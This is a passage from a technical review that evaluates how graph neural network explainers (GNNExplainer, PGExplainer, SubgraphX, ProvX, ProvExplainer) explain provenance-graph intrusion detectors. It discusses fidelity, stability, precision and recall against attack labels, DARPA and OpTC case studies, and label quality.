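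Another approach is to make the altered graphs familiar to the network by training it on them. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) describes two such methods, GInX-Eval, which retrains the network, and *F-Fidelity* (2024), which fine-tunes it. However, a retrained detector is no longer the one that raised the alarm, and it may find new evidence. In *GNNX-BENCH*, a comparison of explainers that alter the graph, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) removed the explanations from their graphs and trained a new network on what was left. It often predicted about as well as the original. The explanations had evidently missed other useful signals in the data, but the original network may not have used those signals.

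### Two ways to remove an edge

An evaluator can remove an edge by deleting it from the graph or by leaving it in place and blocking the message that travels along it. Di Mauro and colleagues show that the two methods give the same result when a network simply adds up its messages, as GIN does, but can differ when the weight of one message depends on the others.

Deleting edges and silencing their messages can give different results when a detector averages over neighbours. Suppose a server has 1,000 neighbours and the explanation keeps only the edge to one of them. Deleting the other 999 edges leaves only the server and that neighbour in the average, so the neighbour's weight rises from 1/1,001 to 1/2. Silencing the messages on those edges instead keeps its weight at 1/1,001. An attack edge that had little influence in the full graph can therefore look sufficient when the other edges are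 deleted but useless when their messages are silenced.

Explainers make the same choice of removal when they build an explanation, which gives them an advantage when the evaluation uses the same kind. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges with two versions of Integrated Gradients, one for each kind of removal, and evaluated both rankings under both kinds. They used nine datasets, including molecules and online discussions but no provenance graphs. For GCN and GATv2, a newer form of GAT, 11 combinations of dataset and network gave usable results. In nine of these, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to produce it.

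The same issue affects GNNExplainer. The PyTorch Geometric version silences messages, and the score of a fixed GNNExplainer ranking depended on the kind of removal in seven of the 11 combinations. Measuring the network's raw score instead of its probability could also change the results. None of these choices is wrong, but a fidelity figure is hard to compare with others unless the paper reports them.

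Explanations can also be manipulated, and Di Mauro and colleagues cite work that constructs ones which score well without explaining the model.

### Stability

A faithful explanation is of limited use if the next run gives a different one. Kosan and colleagues measure stability as the Jaccard overlap between two explanations, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Two ten-edge explanations with an overlap of 0.18 share about three edges.

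They ran each explainer with three random seeds on the same GCN and kept ten edges per graph. The table gives the range of overlap across the three pairs of seeds. The chance column gives the approximate overlap of two random ten-edge lists in a graph of average size.

| Dataset | Average edges per graph | Overlap by chance | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.67–0.76 |
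| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38–0.51 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 31 | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Mutag (molecules) | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.50–0.54 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.88 |

PGExplainer was more stable on every dataset except Mutag. GNNExplainer's overlap fell steadily as the graphs grew, and it was highest on AIDS in large part because ten edges are most of a 16-edge graph. Provenance alerts can have thousands of edges, so GNNExplainer's lists could differ even more from run to run. This test did not include SubgraphX, which took 26.5 hours to explain 435 of the Mutagenicity graphs.

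GNNExplainer's explanations preserved the prediction about equally well across seeds, although the edges changed. Kosan and colleagues conclude that many graphs have several explanations of similar quality. In the web-server alert, the interchangeable pairs e1 with e2 and e1 with e3 have identical fidelity scores but an overlap of only a third.

Instability also makes it hard to compare detectors. When Kosan and colleagues replaced the GCN with a GAT, GIN or GraphSAGE, the overlap between GNNExplainer's new and original lists was 0.17 on IMDB-B and 0.28 on Proteins, almost the same as for two seeds on one network. If a company switched detectors and saw a different explanation for the same alert, it couldn't tell from single runs whether the new detector relied on different events.

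Small changes to the graph can alter explanations too. When Kosan and colleagues added a few random edges, explainers that learn from many graphs, such as PGExplainer, gave more stable explanations than GNNExplainer, and explanations were less stable on dense graphs. On a provenance graph, a few extra log entries or library reads could have a similar effect.

Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, argue that fidelity alone can mislead, because a high score may reflect overfitting to one particular graph. They studied graphs of the possible paths through a program's code and added a consistency measure based on how sensitive explanations are to changes in the input. They also combined the edge rankings of their two best explainers, hoping to get a more reliable result.

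High stability is not evidence of a correct explanation, since a method that always returned the first ten edges in the log would score perfectly across seeds. Disagreement between runs can be useful. If two runs on the web-server alert return different pairs of edges, the two lists together contain the whole attack, while the one edge they share, e1, is not enough to raise the alarm.

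## How much of the attack each explainer recovers

Fidelity compares an explanation with the detector. To compare it with the attack, researchers need labels that identify the attack edges. Suppose an alert graph contains L attack edges, and an explainer returns K edges, h of which are attack edges. The usual measures are:

precision = h / K

recall = h / L

hit = 1 if h is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

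Precision is the share of the explanation that belongs to the attack, and recall is the share of the attack that the explanation contains. Researchers average both measures over all the alerts, and the hit rate is the share of alerts whose explanation counts as a hit. On the web-server alert, an explanation containing the shell launch, the file read and the harmless log entry (e1, e2 and e4) has a precision and recall of two-thirds. An explanation containing only the shell launch and the log entry has a precision of one-half and a recall of one-third. Both explanations count as hits.

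The hit rate is the most lenient of the three measures, since one attack edge among ten is enough to count as a hit. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* similarly argues that a detector metric that rewards finding one useful signal per attack is relevant to triage but doesn't measure how well the detector separates the attack from benign activity. All three measures score a non-attack edge the same whether it is one step from the attack or at the far end of the graph.

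### Seven explainers on OpTC

The widest comparison on provenance graphs is in the ProvX paper. Wu and colleagues ran ProvX and six general explainers on OpTC, with ten edges per alert, and took their attack labels from earlier detection papers.

| Explainer | Hit rate, GCN | Hit rate, GAT | Hit rate, GraphSAGE | Precision, GCN | Precision, GAT | Precision, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
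| Grad-CAM | 0.217 | 0.657 | 0.743 | 0.094 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.264 | 0.796 | 0.720 | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.253 | 0.854 | 0.684 | 0.089 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| PGExplainer | 0.794 | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| SubgraphX | 0.778 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.840 | 0.876 | 0.911 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| ProvX | 0.840 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.101 | 0.129 | 0.131 |

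Recall is between 0.64 and 0.82 for the last four methods in the table and between 0.18 and 0.77 for the first three.

The hit rates of the four perturbation methods (PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and ProvX) differ by about six percentage points on GCN, four on GAT and two on GraphSAGE. These gaps are small for a test of this size. GAT and GraphSAGE each correctly flagged about 270 attack pieces. GCN correctly flagged about 194, so a hit rate of 0.84 on GCN has a margin of error of roughly five points.

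GAT is the only model on which ProvX leads on every measure. On GCN, GNNExplainer has the same hit rate as ProvX and slightly higher precision. On GraphSAGE, GNNExplainer has the highest hit rate, but it hit only two more alerts than ProvX (245 against 243), and SubgraphX has the highest recall, at 0.712 against 0.704. Even ProvX's lead on GAT is doubtful. The reported rates fit whole numbers of alerts only if ProvX explained 270 alerts and the other methods 274. In that case, ProvX and SubgraphX both hit 247 alerts, and their rates differ only because the totals do.

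The detector affects the hit rate at least as much as the choice among these four explainers does. Replacing the GCN with the better of the other two detectors raises each method's hit rate by 7 to 13 points, more than the largest gap between the four on any one detector. The detector affects the other three methods far more. GNN-LRP's hit rate rises from 0.253 on GCN to 0.854 on GAT, although its designers do not list GAT as a supported network.

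Wu and colleagues suggest that decomposition methods do worse because the detectors are generally very confident, which leaves little difference between edge scores, but the results don't fit this explanation well. GNN-LRP and DeepLIFT did worst on the GCN, which was the least accurate of the three detectors and probably not the most confident. Scaling down every score in an alert also leaves the ranking unchanged, and only the ranking determines which ten edges the user sees. A simpler possibility is that the GCN learned less about the attacks, so methods that trace its internal computation had less to find. That wouldn't explain why the perturbation methods did so well on the same network.

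Grad-CAM's figures are also inconsistent, because its average recall (0.247 on GCN and 0.687 on GAT) is higher than its hit rate on both models. Average recall can't exceed the hit rate, since an alert without a hit has a recall of zero and no alert can have a recall above 1. Wu and colleagues must have computed at least one of the two measures differently from how they define it.

The study doesn't compare the explainers with a random choice of ten edges. Attack pieces in OpTC average 92 edges, so a random list would include a particular attack edge about 11% of the time. But the pieces range from 1 to 4,011 edges, and a few very large ones raise the average. In a piece with 46 edges, the chance would be 22%, about the same as Grad-CAM's hit rate on GCN. The three weakest results on that detector could therefore be close to chance.

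Every explainer automatically scores a hit on an alert whose graph has ten edges or fewer, because it returns the whole graph. Grad-CAM missed 78% of the GCN's alerts, so at most 22% of them can be that small. GNNExplainer and ProvX must therefore have found attack edges in many larger alerts to reach their high hit rates.

### What the averages leave out

The hit rates cover only true alarms, but an analyst also receives explanations for false alarms, which contain no attack edges. Of the GCN's test alarms, 58% were true. Across true and false alarms together, GNNExplainer's list would contain an attack edge about 48% of the time on the GCN and 84% on GraphSAGE. Both rates would probably be lower in practice, since Wu and colleagues balanced their data and real machines produce many more benign pieces than malicious ones.

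The recall figures also exclude attack pieces that the detector missed. The GCN detected only 63% of all attack pieces. If a missed piece counts as a recall of zero, ProvX's average recall drops from 0.76 to 0.48 on GCN and from 0.82 to 0.72 on GAT. Because the partitioning can spread one intrusion over many pieces, an explainer may do well on most of them and still miss a whole stage of the attack.

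Precision near 0.1 means that about nine of the ten edges an analyst reads are not labelled as part of the attack. The edge budget accounts for most of this low precision. For any explainer, recall divided by precision on a single alert equals K/L, where K is the number of edges in the explanation and L is the number of labelled attack edges. The relation is only approximate for averages, but it still gives a useful estimate. ProvX's recall on GCN is 7.5 times its precision, so with K = 10, a typical alert has about 1.3 labelled attack edges. The same calculation gives 1.6 for GAT and 1.9 for GraphSAGE.

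If an alert contains only one attack edge, a ten-edge list cannot have a precision above 0.1. Even a perfect explainer would have scored only about 0.13 to 0.19 on these alerts. Wu and colleagues varied the list length, K, from 1 to 20. As expected, longer lists raised the hit rate and recall and usually lowered precision. A fairer test of ranking would cut each list at the number of attack edges in that alert, so a perfect explainer could always reach a precision of 1.

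### Why precision and recall swap places on E3

On the E3 recordings, by contrast, nearly everything ProvX returns is labelled as attack activity, but it returns only a small part of that activity. The ranges below cover the three detectors, with ten edges per alert. The estimate of labelled edges comes from the ratio of recall to precision.

| Data | Precision | Recall | Estimated attack edges per alert | Average edges per attack piece |
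|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpTC | 0.10–0.13 | 0.70–0.82 | 1.3–1.9 | 92 |
| CADETS | 0.90–1.00 | 0.11–0.16 | 56–92 | 105 |
| THEIA | 0.88–0.95 | 0.11–0.14 | 68–87 | 115 |
| TRACE | 1.00 | 0.10–0.13 | 78–101 | 101 |

These are the figures in the first version of the ProvX paper.

Recall is low because the budget limits how many edges an explanation can list. If an alert has 100 attack edges, a list of ten can contain at most a tenth of them. ProvX's recall on TRACE is close to that limit.

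The high precision is largely due to the base rate, the share of all edges that are attack edges. On E3, the estimates imply that between half and nearly all of the edges in a typical attack piece are labelled as attack edges. Ten edges chosen at random would therefore have a precision of about 0.5 to 1.0 and would almost always include at least one attack edge, so ProvX's hit rates of 0.96 to 1.00 on these recordings are very weak evidence of its quality. Its precision on CADETS and THEIA seems better than chance, but by much less than one would think from the raw numbers. On TRACE, there may be no room to improve on chance.

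Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the shape of the attacks. E3 has many hubs, which a short list of edges cannot cover. OpTC's attacks are more scattered, and the edges that matter to the detector there may not be the steps that experts labelled. The explanation for E3 fits its low recall. On OpTC, however, the small number of labelled edges already explains most of the low precision.

Hubs can also affect precision through how edges are labeled. Suppose an alert has 100 edges, all attached to a compromised nginx process, and the attacker was directly responsible for five of them. An explainer returns ten edges, including one of those five. If every edge that touches a compromised process counts as an attack edge, the explanation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10, close to ProvX's scores on TRACE. If only the attacker's own five events count, the same explanation has a precision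 of 0.10 and a recall of 0.20.

Wu and colleagues use a list of attack nodes to mark graph pieces as malicious, but they don't say how they turned node labels into edge labels. A generous rule like the first one would explain why so many edges in the E3 pieces count as attack edges. Even if the labels themselves are correct, precision figures from two datasets are comparable only if the labelling rule and the base rate are similar.

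The E3 figures also cover only ProvX. Wu and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the other six explainers only on OpTC. On E3, they tried those six on a single attack as a case study, which is not enough to tell whether GNNExplainer's average scores there would match ProvX's.

### ProvExplainer and documented entities

The second comparison counts nodes instead of edges. *Explaining Provenance-Based GNN Detectors with Graph Structural Features* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. It is a version of the ProvExplainer paper that uses nine patterns chosen partly by hand. The ground truth is a set of "documented entities", which are the processes, files and network sockets named in attack documentation. The researchers collected these from malware databases such as VirusTotal, technical reports, system manuals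 and the people who created the datasets. Precision is the share of returned nodes that are documented entities, and recall is the share of documented entities that the explainer returns.

A compromised web server with 1,000 connections takes up one place in a list of nodes but could fill an entire list of edges. But a correct node doesn't show which of its events were malicious. Security vendors' documents are also selective. A vendor may list an ordinary Windows library because the malware loaded it, and omit a stolen file because nobody noticed the theft. The explainer would then get credit for returning the library and lose precision for returning the file. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that vendors' documents can be wrong or biased, and they combined several vendors' reports to reduce the problem.

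With a GraphSAGE detector, the rankings were:

| Data | Attack graphs | Best | Second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (TRACE, THEIA and FiveDirections) | 30 | ProvExplainer | GNNExplainer |
| Enterprise and supply-chain attacks | 2,928 | ProvExplainer | PGExplainer |
| Fileless malware | 1,043 | ProvExplainer | SubgraphX |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that ProvExplainer's precision was up to 9.14% higher than that of the general explainers, and its recall up to 6.97% higher. The exception was a GAT detector on the Enterprise and supply-chain attacks, where ProvExplainer lost its lead once explanations exceeded 40 nodes. The researchers attribute this to system noise that enters long explanations. But those attack graphs average 74 and 61 nodes, so a 40-node explanation contains more than half of the graph, and any explainer would have to include a lot of noise in a longer one.

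ProvExplainer also had an advantage because Mukherjee and colleagues selected its patterns for occurring at different rates in attack graphs and benign graphs, while the general explainers are not given attack labels. They also chose to use four levels of the decision tree because that depth gave the best explanations on their datasets. A node that belongs to a typical attack pattern is likely to be part of an attack regardless of what the detector computed. To test whether this explains ProvExplainer's lead, one could rank nodes by the patterns alone. If that ranking found as many documented entities, the lead would reflect knowledge about attacks rather than about how the detector reached its output.

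The DARPA result is the least reliable of the three because it rests on only 30 attack graphs. The detectors also performed poorly on this data, with F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.72, and a faithful explanation of a poor detector may not contain much of the attack.

No general explainer came second on every dataset, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. The DARPA attacks use different payloads and tactics, which suits GNNExplainer because it fits each alert separately. The Enterprise and supply-chain data contain only two attack scenarios, so PGExplainer can learn what the alerts have in common. But PGExplainer also had about a hundred times as many attack graphs to learn from there. Training it on 30 Enterprise graphs would show whether the similarity of the attacks or the number of graphs made the difference.

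Combining ProvExplainer with a general explainer gave the best or nearly the best results on every dataset, and improved precision by 7.22% and recall by 4.86% over the best single explainer. The two explainers take turns, each adding its highest-ranked node that is not yet in the list, so each contributes about 20 nodes to a list of 40. The combination therefore beats ProvExplainer alone only if the other explainer's first 20 choices are better than ProvExplainer's 21st to 40th. This seems likely when the two explainers find different parts of an attack, as they did in the case studies.

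### Three DARPA attacks

Mukherjee and colleagues examined three attacks in detail, with a GAT detector and 40 nodes per explanation.

In the TRACE phishing attack, employees followed a link to a malicious website, which installed a Trojan. The Trojan made many copies of itself and read system and user files. In the first FiveDirections attack, a malicious Firefox extension posing as a password manager installed malware called drakon and ran PowerShell commands. In the second, a hijacked website exploited Firefox to install drakon. The malware gained higher privileges, disguised itself as the Windows program runtimebroker, then contacted the attacker's server and downloaded Copykatz, a tool for stealing passwords.

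| Attack | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX | ProvExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, phishing | the Trojan's staging, including reads of shared libraries and cache files | a benign program, xfce4-appfinder | Firefox running repeatedly to create copies of the Trojan | the installation, the copying and the reading of sensitive files |
| FiveDirections, browser extension | the malicious extension and the malware's template file | access to system folders, common to all the attack graphs | the payload running from an add-on folder and reading Firefox's files | the malware copying itself and reading system files |
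| FiveDirections, Copykatz | four malicious Firefox processes contacting outside addresses | the same four processes | a malicious Firefox process starting another to display local content | the first infection and its spread |

The clearest error is PGExplainer's on TRACE, where its explanation pointed to xfce4-appfinder, a Linux desktop tool that a DARPA script ran to imitate office work. An analyst who followed that explanation would have investigated the simulated activity. Mukherjee and colleagues say that only ProvExplainer captured the file theft.

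That last claim depends on what counts as theft. The "sensitive" files in ProvExplainer's explanation come from folders of font settings, shared libraries and desktop data, which ordinary graphical programs read all the time. GNNExplainer's explanation also includes reads of shared libraries from one of these folders, /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu, but Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the reads as staging in GNNExplainer's case and as the attacker's final goal in ProvExplainer's. The sensitive files in the browser-extension attack also include standard Windows libraries, shell32.dll and wintrust.dll. The Trojan may well have used such files to profile the machine, but the graph alone isn't enough to distinguish that from a program loading what it needs to run.

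In the Copykatz attack, the general explainers GNNExplainer and PGExplainer returned the outside addresses, which a company could block immediately. ProvExplainer's explanation came from two patterns that contain only processes and files. In the Dropper Triangle, a process writes a file and then starts a child process that executes it. The Kite adds a file that both processes depend on. ProvExplainer could use these patterns to trace the infection but not to return a network address. A combined explanation would cover the entry, the spread and the outgoing connections.

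Wu and colleagues give a fourth example, the THEIA intrusion in which the attacker entered through Firefox and planted the program `clean`. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP found almost nothing accurate. GNNExplainer and SubgraphX found part of the attack, but GNNExplainer also included benign behaviour and SubgraphX covered the wrong range of the graph. PGExplainer did best, narrowing the explanation to three fairly accurate groups of edges.

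PGExplainer was the best general explainer in one DARPA case and the worst in another. The number of training alerts may again explain the difference. Wu and colleagues cut the THEIA recording into small pieces, 321 of them malicious, while Mukherjee and colleagues had 8 attack graphs from TRACE. Four attacks are too few to be sure, especially as both teams chose cases that illustrate the strengths of their own systems.

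### Hubs and shared libraries

Benign edges in these explanations come mainly from two kinds of place: busy processes and files that almost every program reads.

Explainers can have trouble telling a busy process's events apart. PGExplainer scores an edge from the vectors of the two nodes it connects, so if nginx is compromised, the edge for serving a page can score nearly as high as the edge for launching a shell. GNNExplainer weights each edge separately, but when a hub has hundreds of similar edges, each has a tiny effect on the detector, and their ranking may depend on the starting weights.

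Shared libraries link unrelated processes, but they also carry real information. One program reading ntdll.dll is routine, but 30 newly created processes reading the same ten libraries could be malware copying itself. ProvExplainer has a pattern for this, the Jellyfish, in which a parent and child process read many of the same files. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well a decision tree could imitate the GAT detector on the DARPA data with only some of the patterns:

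| Features available to the tree | Agreement with the detector |
|---|---|
| Number of nodes and edges | 0.62 |
| Triangles of two processes and a file | 0.62 |
| Internal or external network addresses | 0.80 |
| Squares and Kites (processes that share files) | 0.85 |
| Cascade and Jellyfish | 0.87 |
| All patterns | 0.89 |

A tree that uses only patterns of file sharing reproduces the detector's decisions almost as well as one that uses the full set. This makes it more plausible that an explainer which returns library files is describing the detector correctly, though it doesn't prove that the detector counts shared reads, because a tree can agree with it for other reasons. Each read is harmless by itself, and only the number or arrangement of reads is suspicious. Comparing edges one by one with attack labels can't capture this.

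The same pattern is common in benign activity. Firefox produces Jellyfish shapes when people browse and when system programs use it to download updates, because in both cases it starts a child process that reads the same system files.

ProvExplainer's scoring also favours shared files. In this version, a node's score for a pattern is the number of times the node takes part in it, divided by the pattern's depth in the decision tree. If the root tests for the Jellyfish pattern, a system library that takes part in 30 instances of it scores 30. A stolen document that takes part in one instance of a pattern on the second level scores ½. When an explanation can include only a limited number of nodes, libraries can displace the document, even though the attacker came for it. This scoring is a likely source of the noise that Mukherjee and colleagues saw in long explanations.

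Allowing an explanation more nodes than it needs makes all of this worse. The phishing explanation has 40 nodes, but a detector may need far fewer to still raise the alarm. The remaining places go to nodes with little influence, which are likely to be frequent and well connected.

### Do the proposed reasons hold up?

Mukherjee and colleagues explain PGExplainer's choices by its preference for structure common to all the attack graphs. This fits the browser-extension attack, where it returned access to system folders, and it fits xfce4-appfinder if the DARPA script ran that program during many of the recorded attacks. But PGExplainer's training rewards edges that help preserve the detector's output, so even a common program should not rank highly if it had little effect on that output, unless the training went badly. Either PGExplainer ranked the nodes wrongly or the GAT had learned to associate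 the program with attacks. Deleting the program's nodes and running the detector again would help to distinguish the two, since a large fall in the attack probability would suggest that the GAT had learned the association.

The paper attributes SubgraphX's uneven results to the detector's lack of information about names and other attributes, which it argues leaves the tree search without guidance when choosing which promising subgraphs to explore further. This is partly right. Without names, two files that the same process reads once each look identical to the detector. Removing either has the same effect, so the search has no basis for keeping the stolen file rather than a font file. But GNNExplainer and PGExplainer explained the same detector and faced the same ties, so missing attributes can't be the whole reason. Noise in SubgraphX's sampled Shapley values and the enormous number of possible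 subgraphs are more plausible causes.

The requirement that SubgraphX return a connected subgraph doesn't explain the missing file reads on TRACE either. The copies of the Trojan read the files directly, so each file was one step from a node that could have been in the explanation. SubgraphX probably left the files out because the copying was enough to keep the detector's output high and adding them raised the score too little.

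Their account of GNNExplainer is the least convincing. GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction, but they say it found the malicious extension because isolating that part of the attack splits the graph in two, which changes the prediction and produces a high information gain. They give a similar reason for the Copykatz attack, where masking the edges that record runtimebroker creating the Firefox processes would also split the graph. Searching for the cut that reverses the decision is closer to what ProvX does.

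One could make the weaker claim that GNNExplainer tends to keep an edge if masking it would lower the attack probability, because that would raise the method's loss. But this depends on the edge's effect on the detector, not on whether removing it splits the graph. The graph in the web-server alert has no loops, so removing any one of its five edges splits it. Removing the shell launch (e1) cancels the alarm, while removing the page read (e5) only isolates index.html and leaves the score unchanged. GNNExplainer therefore keeps e1, but keeping e5 would not lower its loss.

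When a detector averages over all nodes, both halves of a divided graph still contribute to its output, so a cut changes the output only by stopping messages that used to cross it. Researchers could test the original claim that GNNExplainer succeeds by cutting the graph. They would compare the weights it gives to edges that have the same effect on the detector, only some of which divide the graph when removed. If both groups received similar weights, cutting the graph would not be the reason for GNNExplainer's success.

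## When the detector itself relies on a benign cue

A benign edge can enter an explanation in three ways:

- **Explainer error:** the edge has little influence on the detector, and the explainer overrated it.
- **Detector reliance:** the edge does influence the detector, so the explainer was right to return it.
- **Label error:** the edge belongs to the attack, but the labels count it as benign.

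In the web-server alert, the detector's formula is known, so it is easy to tell why an explanation disagrees with the labels. If the explainer returns the page read (e5), the explainer is wrong. If it returns the log entry (e4), the detector relies on that entry. If it returns the outgoing connection (e3) and the labels omit e3 because no attack report mentioned it, the labels are wrong, and the explainer's measured precision falls anyway. Real alerts need a test for each cause because the remedies differ. The first calls for another explainer, the second for a retrained detector and the third for better labels.

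### Testing a single edge

The most direct test is to remove the edge and run the detector again. An edge that seems to have no effect needs a second test with some other edges also removed, because a redundant edge such as the file read (e2) matters only when its substitute (e3) is missing.

A fall in the score after removing an edge also has to be compared with the fall from removing other edges, since removing almost any edge may lower the score. In *GInX-Eval* (2023), networks retrained without random edges did about as badly as networks retrained without the edges known to determine the label, on every dataset but one. Some of the random edges were among the correct ones, and others may have been correlated with them. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) reports that random edges did better than real explainers on its measure of unfaithfulness. The fall is good evidence that the detector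 relies on a benign edge only if it is clearly larger than the fall from removing similar edges, such as other file writes by the same process.

Rerunning the explainer with different random seeds helps identify noise. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compares the top six edges over five runs on an artificial dataset. For two GNNExplainer runs, an average of 4.39 edges appeared in only one of the two lists, so the runs shared about four of the six edges. The average for PGExplainer was 1.38. An edge that appears in only one of five runs and has no effect when removed, alone or with others, is probably an explainer error, though an edge that appears in every run may be one too.

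### Randomised and biased detectors

Another test checks whether an explanation depends on what the detector has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and explaining the same input again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. If an explainer highlights the same busy server in a provenance graph for both the trained detector and the randomized one, it may be responding only to the shape of the graph.

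*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies this test to three of the explainers used on provenance graphs. The table shows how strongly the edge rankings for a trained network correlate with those for an untrained one. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the order is the same or exactly reversed.

| Explainer | Molecules | Reddit discussions | Objects in photographs |
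|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.537 | 0.375 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.124 | 0.040 | 0.676 |
| PGExplainer | 0.278 | 0.123 | 0.831 |

On the photographs, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer ranked edges similarly whether or not the network had been trained. The paper suggests that even an untrained GNN extracts some useful information. This is plausible because message passing combines neighbours' features whatever the weights are.

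The low scores, such as GNNExplainer's 0.040 on Reddit, are harder to interpret. A score near zero is the desired result, but an explainer that ranked edges at random would get one too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes this objection and adds that good explanations can do badly on the test. Randomizing only the upper layers of a network barely changes some patterns of activity, so an accurate explanation should still partly resemble the original. A useful control is to run the explainer with two seeds on the trained detector. A correlation of 0.1 with the random detector is informative if the two seeds' rankings correlate at 0.9, but not if they also correlate at only 0.1.

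Randomising the model's weights checks whether explanations depend on its parameters. This evaluates the explainer as a whole and can't settle the status of a single edge, so it is useful to add deletion tests, which check whether the highlighted parts of the input affect the model's output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) combines the two to test explanations of graph models of weather and oceans.

Researchers can also build a detector with a known bias and see whether an explainer finds it. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) does this with artificial graphs made by attaching a small pattern to a larger background graph. The type of background is unrelated to the pattern in the clean version but related to it in the biased version, so a network can use the background as a shortcut. The researchers tune each explainer on the clean network and then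 apply it to the biased one, where a good explanation should include the background. A provenance version could put heavy log writing into most attack graphs and few benign ones. An explainer that never returned those log entries would miss the detector's fault, even if its precision against the attack labels were perfect.

### Auditing the labels

Labels can mark too many nodes as malicious, or too few. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe a common rule that marks every node within two steps of a known attack node as malicious. If bash is the known attack node in the web-server alert, this rule marks all six nodes, including the access log and index.html. Every edge would then connect two "malicious" nodes, and an explainer could return the irrelevant read of index.html without losing precision. Another rule marks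 everything descended from the attack's starting point. Earlier work had marked thousands of nodes in the DARPA recordings as malicious, but Bilot, Pasquier and their co-workers found between 41 and 123 when they checked manually.

Narrow labels, by contrast, can lower an explainer's measured precision. Some mark only the path of the successful attack as malicious, so an explainer that returns a failed exploit attempt is scored as returning benign activity.

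On OpTC, a detector's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of labels. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025), in *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, tested the detector Flash on the same logs with different labels. On one machine, its precision was 0.14 with the labels from the Flash paper and 0.99 with their own, while its recall fell from 0.85 to 0.25. The new labels count everything a malicious process did as malicious, which makes high precision easier to reach, so they are not simply a correction. On another machine, a graph autoencoder's precision was 0.46 with one recent label set and 0.14 with another, even though the two sets largely agree. Wu and colleagues also used labels from earlier detection papers when they compared seven explainers on OpTC, so their precision figures might change considerably with a different set.

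Majorczyk and colleagues also found six machines, missing from the official attack description, that contacted the attackers' control servers in the same way as the known victims or in a similar way. About 40% of processes and 4% of events in the logs had errors, often because the log attached an event to the wrong process. In one case, the log recorded a command shell's exit under an unrelated program that had earlier used the same process number. Three rounds of automatic correction, which took a month of computing, reduced the share of erroneous events to 1.6%. The corrections hardly changed the detectors' scores, but an explanation that contains a misattributed event shows the wrong program.

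An audit should therefore start with the raw log. For each supposedly benign edge, the auditor can check which process performed the event, whether that process descended from the intrusion, and whether the event came after the compromise. Majorczyk and colleagues propose at least three labels: malicious, related to malicious activity, and benign. The second would suit ordinary library reads by a compromised process, which a binary label always misrepresents.

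### Detecting attacks from names

If an edge passes these tests and is still benign, the detector has probably learned a shortcut. Research on simpler detectors suggests that one likely shortcut is relying on unfamiliar names.

Velox, a simple network from Bilot and colleagues, matched the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets. For each event, it uses Word2Vec to turn the text of the two endpoints, such as a command line and a file path, into vectors. A small network then predicts the event type from those two vectors, and the prediction error is the anomaly score. Velox has no message passing and uses no information from neighbouring events. Of the systems tested on CADETS, only Velox and the graph-based detector Orthrus found all three attacks with high precision, and Velox used much less time and memory. Bilot and Pasquier write that they had not expected text alone to detect these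 attacks so effectively.

Lorenzo Guerra and colleagues went further in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* by including a detector with no learned weights, an allowlist that flags every process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Velox, Orthrus, Magic (trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a graph) and their own reference model, Theseus, which combines a GNN with a Transformer.

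The researchers evaluated all the systems under the same rules on four E3 recordings. They used validation data to choose which version of each learned model to keep, and set its alarm threshold at the highest score of any benign process in that data. They ran each model with five seeds and scored only processes. The table reports F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Recording | Text fields filled in | Allowlist precision | Allowlist recall | Allowlist F1 | Best learned F1 |
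|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 24% | 0.429 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0 (all four) |
| TRACE | 53% | 0.057 | 0.816 | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| THEIA | 87% | 0.177 | 0.597 | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist has the best F1 on every recording, but its scores on CADETS and FiveDirections are low, and everything else scored even lower. On CADETS it found about 1% of the attack processes, and Velox had much higher precision (0.883) than the allowlist. On TRACE, the allowlist found four-fifths of the attack processes from unfamiliar names alone, but about 94% of its alarms were false.

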